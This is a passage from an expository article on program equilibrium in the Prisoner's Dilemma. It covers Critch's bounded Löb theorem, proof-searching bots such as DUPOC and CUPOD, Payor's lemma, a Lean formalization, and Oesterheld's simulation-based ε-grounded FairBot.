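A simpler program that did what PrudentBot does would break this balance, but no modal agent with a single layer of boxes can do it. At world 0 FairBot cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does, so a single-layer agent must treat the two alike at world 1. FairBot keeps cooperating only if the agent cooperates with it at every world. To keep FairBot's cooperation, the agent must therefore also cooperate with CooperateBot at world 1, and because CooperateBot never changes its behaviour, the agent cooperates with it at every later world too. More layers don't help, because FairBot and PrudentBot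 are unexploitable and PrudentBot already gets the most possible from all three programs. The mixture is therefore an equilibrium even if the players can submit any modal agent.

The same payoff deductions for proof search also allow worse equilibria. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, as is a mixture of DefectBot with an occasional FairBot, which yields an average payoff of 0. The cooperative mixture is also unstable in a population where each type of program grows in proportion to its payoff. In simulations with a small ε, the shares of the four programs drifted slowly away from the mixture and, from almost every starting point, entered a long cycle. FairBots made up nearly the whole population most of the time. CooperateBots then spread because they avoided the deduction, PrudentBots multiplied by exploiting them, and FairBots replaced the PrudentBots because their deductions were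 smaller. DefectBots stayed rare throughout. There is no proof that the cycle must occur, and the simulations included only these four programs.

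## Critch's version for programs with limited proof search

Andrew Critch, then a research fellow at MIRI, criticized the 2014 paper mainly because FairBot isn't an algorithm. In his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, he asked whether Löbian cooperation was only a side effect of giving the programs infinite resources. Infinity does have such effects. For example, an infinite set, unlike a finite one, can be the same size as a part of itself. Two FairBots might likewise cooperate only because an infinite reasoner can model itself more completely than a finite one.

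Critch's example was a FairBot that checks only proofs of length up to 10^100. Let P be "this program cooperates with its copy". The program's code guarantees that if P has a proof within the limit, then P is true. Löb's theorem needs a stronger guarantee, that P is true if it has a proof of any length. The code can't provide this because the program never checks proofs beyond its limit, so the ordinary theorem doesn't settle whether the program cooperates with its copy.

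Most people expect it to defect, because each copy seems to wait for a proof about the other until both searches run out. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got the answer wrong at first. At later talks, about 95% of roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty guessed that the programs would defect.

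Some people did expect cooperation, including Paul Christiano, whose confidence helped persuade Critch to look for a proof. Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof, and he suspected that nobody had written one up because the claim was false. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he explained why earlier results by the logician Pavel Pudlák and in LessWrong posts on length-limited proofs didn't quite apply. The programs' code often mentions the maximum length of the proofs about them, and Critch spent most of his effort working around this.

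### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

□ₖP means "P has a proof of at most k characters". Critch counts characters because a three-line proof could still have a line too long for any computer to store. His proof system S can be Peano arithmetic with two additions. Numbers are written in binary, so k takes about lg k characters, where lg is the base-2 logarithm. S also allows abbreviations, so a huge number that appears many times in a proof needs to be written out only once.

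The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "the FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". Critch published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, restate the case that matters for programs. Let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than lg k. If, for some number k₁,

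S ⊢ for all k > k₁: □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k₂ such that

S ⊢ for all k > k₂: p(k).

This has the same form as Löb's theorem, with a limit f(k) on the length of the proof inside the box.

"Faster than lg k" means that f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of lg k. Without a condition like this, the theorem would be false. Any proof of p(k) has to contain the number k, which takes about lg k characters. If f(k) were half of lg k, no statement about k would have a proof that short, so the theorem's assumption would hold trivially even for a false statement such as "k differs from itself". The 2016 preprint has the right definition, but the one Critch and colleagues printed in 2022 only requires f(k) to exceed some positive multiple of lg k, which is too weak because it allows f(k) to be half of lg k.

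The general theorem in the preprint also takes into account that S may need more than n characters to prove that P has a proof of n characters. Critch writes e(n) for an upper limit on the number of characters needed, and he requires f(k) to grow faster than e(c lg k) for every constant c. He expects e(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a real theorem prover, because a computer can check a well-organised proof in time proportional to its length. If so, f(k) only has to grow faster than lg k.

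### Why DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy

In 2016, Critch used the name FairBot_k for a program that works exactly like FairBot, except that its proofs are limited to k characters. The 2022 paper calls it DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Let p(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. This is the theorem's assumption with f(k) = k, so DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold k₂.

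The theorem's proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while keeping count of characters. For DUPOC(k), √k is a convenient intermediate length because for large k it is far more than lg k and far less than k. If k is 10^12, for example, √k is a million and lg k is about 40. We also suppose that e(n) is at most e·n for some constant e.

1. Construct a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k)". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves, and Critch extends it to sentences that contain a variable k.
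2. Suppose that ψ(k) does have a proof of at most √k characters. S can then prove that this proof exists, using at most e√k characters.
3. Put the two proofs together. ψ(k) is a conditional, and the proof in step 2 establishes its "if" part, so together they prove p(k). The combined length is about √k + e√k, plus some multiple of lg k for writing k. For large k this is less than k.
4. So p(k) has a proof within DUPOC(k)'s limit. DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true.
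5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k). But that is what ψ(k) states, so S has now proved ψ(k) for all large k.
6. This proof covers all large k at once and has some fixed length N. Adding a line that fills in one particular k turns it into a proof of ψ(k) for that k, with about 2N + lg k characters. For large k this is less than √k. So ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, and by step 5, p(k) is true.

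Step 6 is the reason for treating k as a variable. One proof then covers every large k, so a higher limit adds only the few characters needed to write a larger number. If each k needed its own proof, the proofs might grow as fast as the limits.

Like FairBot, DUPOC(k) is unexploitable as long as its proof system proves only true statements, so for large k two copies form a program equilibrium. If k is too small for any relevant proof, both copies defect.

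A less welcome result also holds for limited searches. Critch's IndignationBot defects if it can prove that its opponent would defect if IndignationBot cooperated. For large k, it defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot, which never defects. To see why, suppose there is a short proof that IndignationBot defects. In logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so a few more lines extend this to a proof that "if IndignationBot cooperates, its opponent defects". IndignationBot would find that proof and defect. A short proof of its defection would thus make it defect, so by the theorem it does defect for large k. The argument uses no facts about the opponent, so it applies to all of them.

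Critch suspected that such results extended beyond formal logic to other reasoning systems, perhaps even neural networks designed for abstract reasoning. He acknowledged that this was much harder to make precise. The theorem covers only systems that write and check proofs.

### Programs with different limits

Two people who write DUPOC separately will probably choose different limits, m and n. If the limits are very far apart, the programs may not cooperate. A proof about DUPOC(n) must include its code, and the code contains n. If writing n takes more than m characters, DUPOC(m) can't find any proof about its opponent, so it defects. DUPOC(n) also defects, since no sound proof can show that DUPOC(m) cooperates.

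Critch addresses this by letting a program search for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. A program with parameter k that faces an opponent of ℓ characters searches for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where G is an increasing function. He calls a program G-fair if S can prove that the program cooperates whenever it finds such a proof that its opponent cooperates. A G-fair program may also cooperate for other reasons, so CooperateBot qualifies.

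Critch proves that for any two G-fair programs A and B, there is a threshold r such that A with parameter m and B with parameter n cooperate whenever m and n both exceed r. The function G must satisfy G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f grows more slowly than k but fast enough for the bounded Löb theorem. If e(n) is proportional to n, f(k) can be (lg k)², and the requirement becomes G(ℓ) > 6ℓ². With G(ℓ) = 7ℓ², a program facing a 1,000-character opponent would extend its search by 7 million characters.

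The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to a single statement about all the pairs. Let p(k) be "A and B cooperate whenever m and n are both greater than k". Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Substituting particular values of m and n gives a proof that the corresponding A and B cooperate, and G leaves enough room for both programs to find it. Both then cooperate, so p(k) is true. This satisfies the theorem's assumption, so S proves p(k) for all large k.

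Like the unlimited FairBots, the two programs can differ in code and programming language. DUPOC(k) as defined above doesn't extend its proof search when its opponent's code is longer, so it needs that change before this result applies.

### From the preprint to the journal

*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), the published article, keeps both the bounded Löb theorem and the theorem on robust cooperation. Its abstract presents the Löb result as being about formal proof systems with limited resources, such as theorem provers and software that verifies other software. The preprint's abstract starts with systems that can refer to themselves and then moves on to their game theory.

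In the preprint, Critch also used the programs to criticise causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same time. Neither can affect what the other prints, so under causal decision theory each should print "defect". Critch replied that it is logically impossible for one FairBot to defect while the other cooperates. The article no longer cites the works on causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem that the preprint cited for this argument, or those on AI policy. It adds a textbook on provability logic and an earlier paper by Pudlák on the lengths of consistency proofs.

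### Stevens's objection about non-standard numbers

In July 2016 Patrick Stevens (2016) objected to the fourth version of the preprint in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*. He accepted that the theorem and its proof might be correct, but he doubted that the theorem applied to real programs. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures, called non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" greater than all the ordinary ones. An agent that reasons within Peano arithmetic can't tell which structure it is describing. Stevens feared that the threshold k₂ might be one of these extra numbers. The theorem would then cover only programs whose limits exceed every ordinary number, and nobody can run such a program.

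The objection fails because "there is a number k₂" is a claim about the proof system S, not a sentence inside it. The theorem says that for some whole number k₂, S proves a sentence in which that number is written out in digits. A written proof contains only finitely many digits, so k₂ can't be non-standard. If the claim were instead a sentence that S proves, a non-standard number could make it true in some models. Stevens's own formula also places the claim outside S, but he then reinterprets the whole formula inside a non-standard model.

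We can also infer what the program does from S's proof, provided S is consistent. If S proved that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy for some ordinary k, but DUPOC(k) in fact defected, S could also prove the defection by tracing the program's finite run, so S would be inconsistent.

Later versions state the theorem in a way that avoids the problem, but they don't discuss Stevens. Critch revised the preprint a month after Stevens's objection without citing or thanking him, and the 2019 article doesn't cite Stevens's note either. The 2022 restatement specifies that k₂ is a natural number and places it outside the proof system.

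A related difficulty does exist for unusual choices of f. The preprint's theorem requires only that f grow fast enough, but the proof also needs S to prove that it does. Some computable functions grow fast enough even though S can't prove it. DUPOC(k) avoids the difficulty because S can easily prove that k grows faster than lg k.

### How long the search would take

The threshold k₂ could still be impractically large, and Critch doesn't calculate it. Step 6 of the proof needs √k to exceed about 2N, so if the general proof took 10,000 characters, k would have to exceed about 400 million. Using an intermediate length larger than √k would reduce this figure. Critch and colleagues list as open problems how to track the required lengths systematically and how to make Barasz and Herreshoff's software report them. They think a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be enough to prove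 a much easier statement, that DefectBot defects, in any reasonable proof language.

The search would be very slow. In the 2022 paper, DUPOC(k) tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and the number grows exponentially with length. Critch and colleagues acknowledge Oesterheld's concern that the search could require too much computation to be practical.

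They reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works well for programs whose authors know roughly what opponent to expect. The more the opponent's code can vary, the more of the proof the program has to find for itself. Reordering also helps only when a proof exists, so against DefectBot, DUPOC(k) still has to try every string before it defects.

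Real theorem provers use rules of thumb to search selectively. Critch and colleagues conjecture that with this kind of search, two copies of DUPOC(k) could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate. They leave open the problem of building the programs in Coq or HOL, two systems for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The bounded theorem also leaves much of the 2014 paper without a finite counterpart. MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016) presented Critch's result as an answer to readers who worried that some of the earlier results would not carry over to finite computations. The result resolves that worry for FairBot. Critch thought in 2016 that the other modal agents would probably have finite versions too, but in 2021 Barasz and colleagues updated the online listing of their paper to state that finite versions of its results "have yet to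 be proved". Whether a bounded PrudentBot exists was still an open problem in 2022.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to Löbian cooperation for programs with unlimited proof search. His lemma states:

If S ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then S ⊢ x.

In words, suppose S proves that x is true if "if x is provable, then x" is provable. Then S proves x. The proof needs only two basic facts about provability, that S can prove of anything it proves that it is provable, and that whatever follows from provable statements by a provable conditional is itself provable. Each of the following lines is a theorem of S:

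1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not it is provable.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Given a proof of x, line 1 turns it into a proof of "□x → x".
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the lemma's assumption.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). S has proved line 4, so it can prove that line 4 is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so one could apply that theorem to get x. Payor's proof instead derives x in two more lines, without using a self-referring sentence like ψ. However, the lemma requires a stronger assumption than Löb's theorem does.

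A program can use the lemma by cooperating when it proves "if x is provable, then x" (□x → x), where x is the desired cooperation. A forum post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, points out that this condition is equivalent to FairBot's. Line 2 gives one direction, and Löb's theorem, which S can prove about itself, gives the other. Payor's condition therefore doesn't change how the programs behave, but it makes their cooperation easier to prove. With a limited search the two conditions can differ, because a proof of □x → x may fit within a limit that every proof of x exceeds.

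The post also asks whether every unexploitable modal agent of rank 0 that cooperates with a copy of itself is equivalent to FairBot. A reader replied with a counterexample, a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program, because PA+1 can't prove that the program defects against DefectBot.

Critch used Payor's lemma for groups. Let E be "every member of the group cooperates", and let each member cooperate if it proves "if E is provable, then E". S can verify from the members' code that they all follow this rule, so it proves □(□E → E) → E. This is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x, so S proves E. Each member can then prove "if E is provable, then E", and they all cooperate. The argument works for a group of any size, and the members' programs can differ as long as S can verify that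 each follows the rule.

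## The 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell on open-source game theory

In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, applied the bounded Löb theorem to several new programs and presented them as models of institutions. They treat an institution as a program whose code is its operating procedures, since a company can read another company's bylaws much as a program can read another program's code. Tennenholtz had Internet software in mind, and a 2010 article by Adam Kalai and others used similar mathematics for commitments between human institutions, such as legal contracts. Critch and colleagues want the theory to cover both software and human institutions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, add government constitutions as another example.

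Oesterheld was more doubtful about people. He told Filan that it is hard to imagine a human equivalent of readable source code, because nobody can run another person. Institutions fall between programs and people, since they have written rules but people decide how to apply them.

Critch and colleagues argue that contemporary game theory is ill-equipped for these games. Game theorists usually start from a table of payoffs and ask what the players will choose. In a program game, they first have to work out what two programs do when they play each other, which can be hard even when both programs are a few lines long. Designers who can't foresee the outcome of a single game can hardly be in equilibrium with each other. Critch and colleagues therefore study the outcomes themselves, whether or not anyone would want to submit the programs. Their complaint about this missing first step is fair,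 but once the outcomes are known, the ordinary tools apply again, and a program equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium.

Their other argument concerns Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mediator recommends an equilibrium to two players who meet once. Each player has a reason to follow the recommendation only if she expects the other to follow it, so whatever convinces them must give each some insight into the other. Critch and colleagues ask why the players wouldn't use that insight to show each other binding commitments and so reach a better outcome. The argument has some force in games with several equilibria, but it is weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can predict the other's defection from the payoffs, without any insight into how the other decides.

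### Two programs that default to cooperation

DUPOC(k) defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. Its mirror image, CUPOD(k), cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection:

```
CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
    that opponent defects against CUPOD(k):
        defect
    otherwise:
        cooperate
```

Against DefectBot, CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets -1, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in 10 characters. Such a proof easily fits in 10^9 characters, so CUPOD(10^9) defects.

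CUPOD(k) never exploits an opponent, because it defects only after proving that its opponent defects, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. DUPOC(k), in contrast, is guaranteed never to be exploited. Two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other if k is large, though many readers of the paper expected CUPOD(k), which looks like the nicer program, to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC(k).

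Critch and colleagues describe several mistakes that lead people to the wrong answer. One is to work up from smaller limits, as one might solve a repeated game from its last round, even though CUPOD(k) bases its choice on a proof about its copy, which has the same limit. Another is to suppose that cooperation and defection are both consistent answers, when only one can be right because the program is deterministic and always halts. The most common mistake is to picture an endless chain, in which CUPOD(k) must prove that its copy proves that CUPOD(k) proves, and so on. People who reason this way conclude that no finite proof could contain the chain, so the search would fail and both copies would cooperate.

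The bounded Löb theorem shows that a short proof exists after all. Let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CUPOD(k) finds it and defects, so the proof system S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k). By the theorem, p(k) is provable for all large enough k. The same argument applies to DUPOC(k), with cooperation in place of defection.

| | Two copies of DUPOC(k) | Two copies of CUPOD(k) |
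|---|---|---|
| Statement p(k) | "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy" | "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy" |
| Action after finding a proof of p(k) | Cooperate | Defect |
| Outcome for large k | Both cooperate and get 2 | Both defect and get 0 |
| Outcome if k is too small for any relevant proof | Both defect and get 0 | Both cooperate and get 2 |

The default action decides the outcome only when the programs can't find a useful proof. Two CUPODs cooperate if their searches are too short to prove that the other will defect. With a long enough search, each finds that proof and defects, which leaves both worse off.

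### The cooperative affidavit

Critch and colleagues use this contrast to argue that an institution about to open its inner workings to others should first move from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones. Otherwise, two institutions that had been giving each other the benefit of the doubt could each become confident that the other will defect, and therefore defect themselves.

The paper proposes a document called a cooperative affidavit for DUPOC-like institutions. Representatives of institutions A and B inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their records to a signed statement predicting that A and B will cooperate. Members of both institutions can read the affidavit and conclude that the other side will cooperate. Each institution's policies make it cooperate once it reaches that conclusion, so both do. The affidavit is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

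Critch and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning is circular, but Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments are valid. They retell a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. The cure is bound to work for a patient who reasons as the theorem requires.

People may not reason this way. They can read a prediction without believing it, and the affidavit works only if its readers believe the prediction before the policies take effect. The proof of the bounded theorem relies on the self-referring sentence ψ(k) for this step, and the affidavit has no counterpart to it. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem also has a proof that refers to itself as a whole, which would bring the mathematics closer to the affidavit. The proof of Payor's lemma doesn't use ψ, but the lemma starts from a stronger assumption than Löb's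 theorem.

The results also require a reasoner that can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to those derivations and the resources they use. Critch and colleagues expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, but they leave a precise definition of "belief" to later work. They give currency crises as a possible example of self-fulfilling prophecies among people, but quote Paul Krugman's warning that self-fulfilling crises are very hard to distinguish from those that reasonable worries about the future made inevitable.

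People often ask whether these results depend on the rigidity of logic, so the paper includes a DUPOC that acts partly at random. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.95, these values are 0.90 and 0.9025. Critch and colleagues take this as a sign that such prophecies could also arise between agents that see each other imperfectly. The result itself covers a narrower case, in which each copy still reads all of the other's code and needs an exact proof about the probability, so only their actions are uncertain.

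### Cooperating if cooperation implies cooperation

DUPOC(k) looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, without any conditions. A negotiator might more naturally ask whether her own cooperation would be matched. Critch and colleagues turn this question into a program called CIMCIC(k), for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation":

```
CIMCIC(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
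    "if CIMCIC(k) cooperates, opponent cooperates":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

"If" has the meaning it has in logic, where a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false or its "then" part is true, even if neither part causes the other. CIMCIC(k) is unexploitable because it cooperates only when it has proved that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. So whenever it cooperates, its opponent also cooperates.

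Two copies of CIMCIC(k) cooperate when k is large, although they look as though they should get stuck waiting for each other. Let p(k) be the statement "both copies of CIMCIC(k) cooperate", and suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters. Adding a fixed number c of characters turns this into a proof of the conditional, because p(k) includes the conditional's "then" part. If k is at least 2c, the longer proof fits within the limit, so both copies find it and cooperate. Thus a short enough proof of p(k) makes p(k) true, and this implication is the assumption of the bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k/2. The same reasoning shows that DUPOC(k) and CIMCIC(k) cooperate with each other, because a short proof that both cooperate gives each program what it is searching for.

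A similar program, DIMCID(k), defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It is meant to preempt an opponent that would exploit it. Critch and colleagues give as an easy exercise that DIMCID(k) and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove this wrong for large k, where DIMCID(k) defects against every program.

DIMCID(k) is Critch's IndignationBot under another name. He had reached the same conclusion about IndignationBot years earlier, by essentially the same argument. The answer in the 2022 paper is right only when k is too small for the program to find a proof of its conditional.

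CIMCIC(k) avoids this outcome, although it also searches for a proof of a conditional about itself. A proof that CIMCIC(k) defects would make its conditional true, so the program would cooperate, contradicting the proof. A sound system therefore has no such proof within the limit. A proof that DIMCID(k) defects, however, would cause it to defect.

### Ten open problems

Critch and colleagues list ten open problems. Three concern the outcome of a single match: DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k), CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k), and DUPOC(k) against DIMCID(k). None of these matches has an obvious self-fulfilling statement to which the bounded Löb theorem applies.

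Two of the problems are in logic. One is to produce the self-referring proof of Löb's theorem, and the other is to develop a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths. Two more are in software, where the tasks are to build a working DUPOC and a version of Barasz and Herreshoff's program that reports the proof lengths needed.

Two of the problems are to design new programs. One is a PrudentBot with a limited search. The other is a program for a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting than defection and does more harm. In the paper's example, both players get 2 if they both cooperate, 1 if they both defect and 0 if they both encroach. A sensible program would cooperate if it can prove mutual cooperation. If it can't, it would defect if it can prove mutual defection, and otherwise encroach. This is difficult because the proof about mutual defection has to take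 into account that the search for mutual cooperation failed.

DUPOC(k) rewards only cooperation that it can verify, which Critch and colleagues call legible cooperation. It defects against an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled for it to verify this. It also cooperates with the programs that Critch called G-fair, which reward legible cooperation themselves. The remaining problem is to find conditions under which a population that contains some DUPOCs evolves until every program in it is G-fair.

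### Exchanging the two actions in a proof

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates. If the proof system treats the two actions alike, the programs are mirror images, so one would expect them to choose opposite actions. DUPOC(k) is unexploitable, so it can't be the one that cooperates. But a proof system need not treat the actions alike. If it represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, for example, exchanging the actions in a proof means exchanging 0 and 1, which can turn a valid proof into nonsense.

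Duclaux and colleagues get around this by choosing the proof system. Critch and colleagues had left S open, apart from some assumptions about its efficiency. The new S is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. The axiom doesn't determine which is which. The length of a proof is its number of symbols, whatever the symbols are. The argument then runs as follows:

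1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two action symbols in every line. The axioms of arithmetic don't contain these symbols, and the new axiom is symmetric, so the result is again a proof, with the same length.
2. Exchange the actions in the code of DUPOC(k), including the statement it searches for. The result is CUPOD(k). The same exchange turns CUPOD(k) into DUPOC(k).
3. By step 1, a search and its exchanged version either both succeed or both fail. If we exchange the actions in both programs of a match, each program's choice is therefore exchanged as well.
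4. Doing this to DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) gives CUPOD(k) against DUPOC(k), which is the same match. So CUPOD(k) must choose the opposite of what DUPOC(k) chooses.
5. DUPOC(k) never cooperates with a defector. It therefore defects, and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

S can refer to a program only through a number that encodes it. If this number were written out in digits, exchanging the action symbols would leave it unchanged, so the new statement would still be about the old program. Duclaux and colleagues refer to a program by a template and an instruction to fill in the two action symbols in a certain order, so that exchanging the symbols changes the program as intended.

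The result holds for every k. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC(k) gets 3 and CUPOD(k) gets -1. For large k, this completes the table for players who can submit only these two programs:

| | Player 2 submits DUPOC(k) | Player 2 submits CUPOD(k) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits DUPOC(k)** | 2, 2 | 3, -1 |
| **Player 1 submits CUPOD(k)** | -1, 3 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against CUPOD(k). A player earns 3 more by submitting DUPOC(k) than CUPOD(k), whichever of the two the other player submits, so the choice between the programs is not a dilemma. A pair of CUPODs is therefore not a program equilibrium, since either player would gain by switching to DUPOC(k).

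The proof covers only this S and two programs with the same limit. If CUPOD's limit were large enough for a proof to trace DUPOC's entire search, CUPOD could prove any defection by DUPOC and would defect too.

### A proof that a computer can check

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote out the theory in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Someone had already done this for the modal agents of 2014, which have unlimited proof searches, but the new version keeps track of proof lengths. It has about 159,000 lines and some 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months.

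Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the Lean code. Lean's core, called the kernel, checks every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust the agents. The kernel can't check whether the definitions mean what they should. Duclaux and colleagues reduce this risk by basing everything on ten definitions, which a person can read, and on an existing Lean library for logic. The computer checks proofs about what the programs' searches would find. It never runs the searches themselves, which would take far too long.

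More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, proves that S can verify its own proofs with proofs of reasonable length, which the bounded Löb theorem requires and Critch and colleagues had assumed. They assumed that verifying a proof of n characters takes a proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their S, a polynomial of degree 16. This is still enough, because the argument can use intermediate proofs whose length is a power of lg k, the base-2 logarithm of k, and even the 16th power of such a length is far smaller than k when k is large. An intermediate length of √k would no longer work, since its 16th power is k^8.

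"Eventually" can require a very large k here. Since (lg k)^16 stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10^32, this argument guarantees nothing for smaller limits. The actual threshold may be much lower, but the formalization doesn't compute it.

### Proving that a search fails

Lean confirmed the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program's match against a copy of itself. The other nine remain undecided because, in each, a program needs a short proof that another program's search fails.

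A simple example is CupodTrollBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD(k) and otherwise cooperates. When it plays DUPOC(k), that statement is false, so its proof search fails and it cooperates. DUPOC(k) should cooperate too, but it first has to prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. This requires a proof, within DUPOC(k)'s own limit k, that no proof of length k shows the code of DUPOC(k) to be identical to that of CUPOD(k). If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate; otherwise DUPOC(k) defects and gets 3.

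S can quickly prove that the two codes differ, but this isn't enough, because a proof that they are identical could also exist if S were inconsistent. To rule that out, S has to prove that it contains no contradiction of about length k. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction." Gödel's theorem prevents S from proving this for all n at once, but S can prove it for any single n by checking the finitely many possible proofs. What DUPOC(k) does depends on the length of the shortest proof of Con(n).

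Harvey Friedman raised this question in 1979, and logicians have studied it since. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) recounts that Friedman showed the proof must have length at least n^ε for some positive ε. He also asked whether some fixed power of n is always enough, and it turned out to be. For one type of proof system, the lower bound has since risen to roughly n/(log n)². DUPOC(k) needs a sharper answer because its search has the same limit as the search it reasons about. A proof of length about n would be short enough, but n² would be far too long. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and, to their knowledge, it is open. They show that if DUPOC(k) does find its proof against CupodTrollBot, then S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols.

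No general rule can guarantee that failed searches have short proofs of failure. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof that it defects against its copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. In a sound system the search must fail, because a proof of defection would make the program cooperate, so the program defects. If there were a proof within the limit that the search fails, it would amount to a proof that the program defects, and the search would have found it.

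Of the other open problems from 2022, DUPOC(k) against DIMCID(k) avoids this obstacle. DIMCID(k) always defects for large k, so DUPOC(k) does too. CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k) runs into the obstacle and remains unsettled, though Critch and colleagues had already narrowed it to three possible outcomes. If CIMCIC(k) can prove its conditional, both programs cooperate. If it can't, but CUPOD(k) can prove that CIMCIC(k) defects, both defect. If both proof searches fail, CUPOD(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects. Duclaux and colleagues link which outcome occurs to bounded consistency.

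Critch, Dennis and Russell count the problem of a bounded PrudentBot as solved, since they can write the program down. It makes both of PrudentBot's checks in S, with proofs of length at most k. But it may not behave as PrudentBot was meant to. To cooperate with DUPOC(k), it must prove that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, which means proving that DUPOC's search fails. If no such proof fits within the limit, the bounded PrudentBot defects against DUPOC(k), against its own copy and against all the other programs in a list of 14.

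The 2014 PrudentBot did this check in the stronger system PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent. A bounded version could probably do the same, because a system that assumes that S is consistent proves Con(n) for any particular n in a few lines. Duclaux and colleagues let every program search for proofs only in S, so their version would need a longer search.

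## Oesterheld's program that simulates its opponent

FairBot and its relatives improve on CliqueBot by proving things about the opponent's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* raises the practical objection that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the opponent's output if the opponent is a large neural network. A network is a program too, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and a person can learn very little about what the network will do by reading them.

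The objection matters less if the proofs represent well-founded beliefs, as Filan and Oesterheld think they do. Oesterheld himself went back to the simpler idea of running the opponent's code, which works even if nobody understands how that code produces its answers.

Copycat, the program that runs its opponent and copies the result, leads to cooperation when only one player uses it. If player 1 submits Copycat and player 2 reads it before choosing a program, player 2 gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so player 2 cooperates. But Copycat fails when both players submit it, because each copy runs the other forever.

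### A coin flip before each simulation

Oesterheld solved this by adding a small chance of cooperating without looking at the opponent at all:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent on my code
        do whatever it does
```

When two copies play each other, the first will probably run the second, which will probably run the first again, and so on. But each run has a probability ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1.

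The last run in the chain cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one after it, back to the first. So the two programs always cooperate with each other, however small ε is and however long the chain is.

Each run leads on average to 1 − ε further runs, as the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out. The average number of runs, counting the first, is therefore

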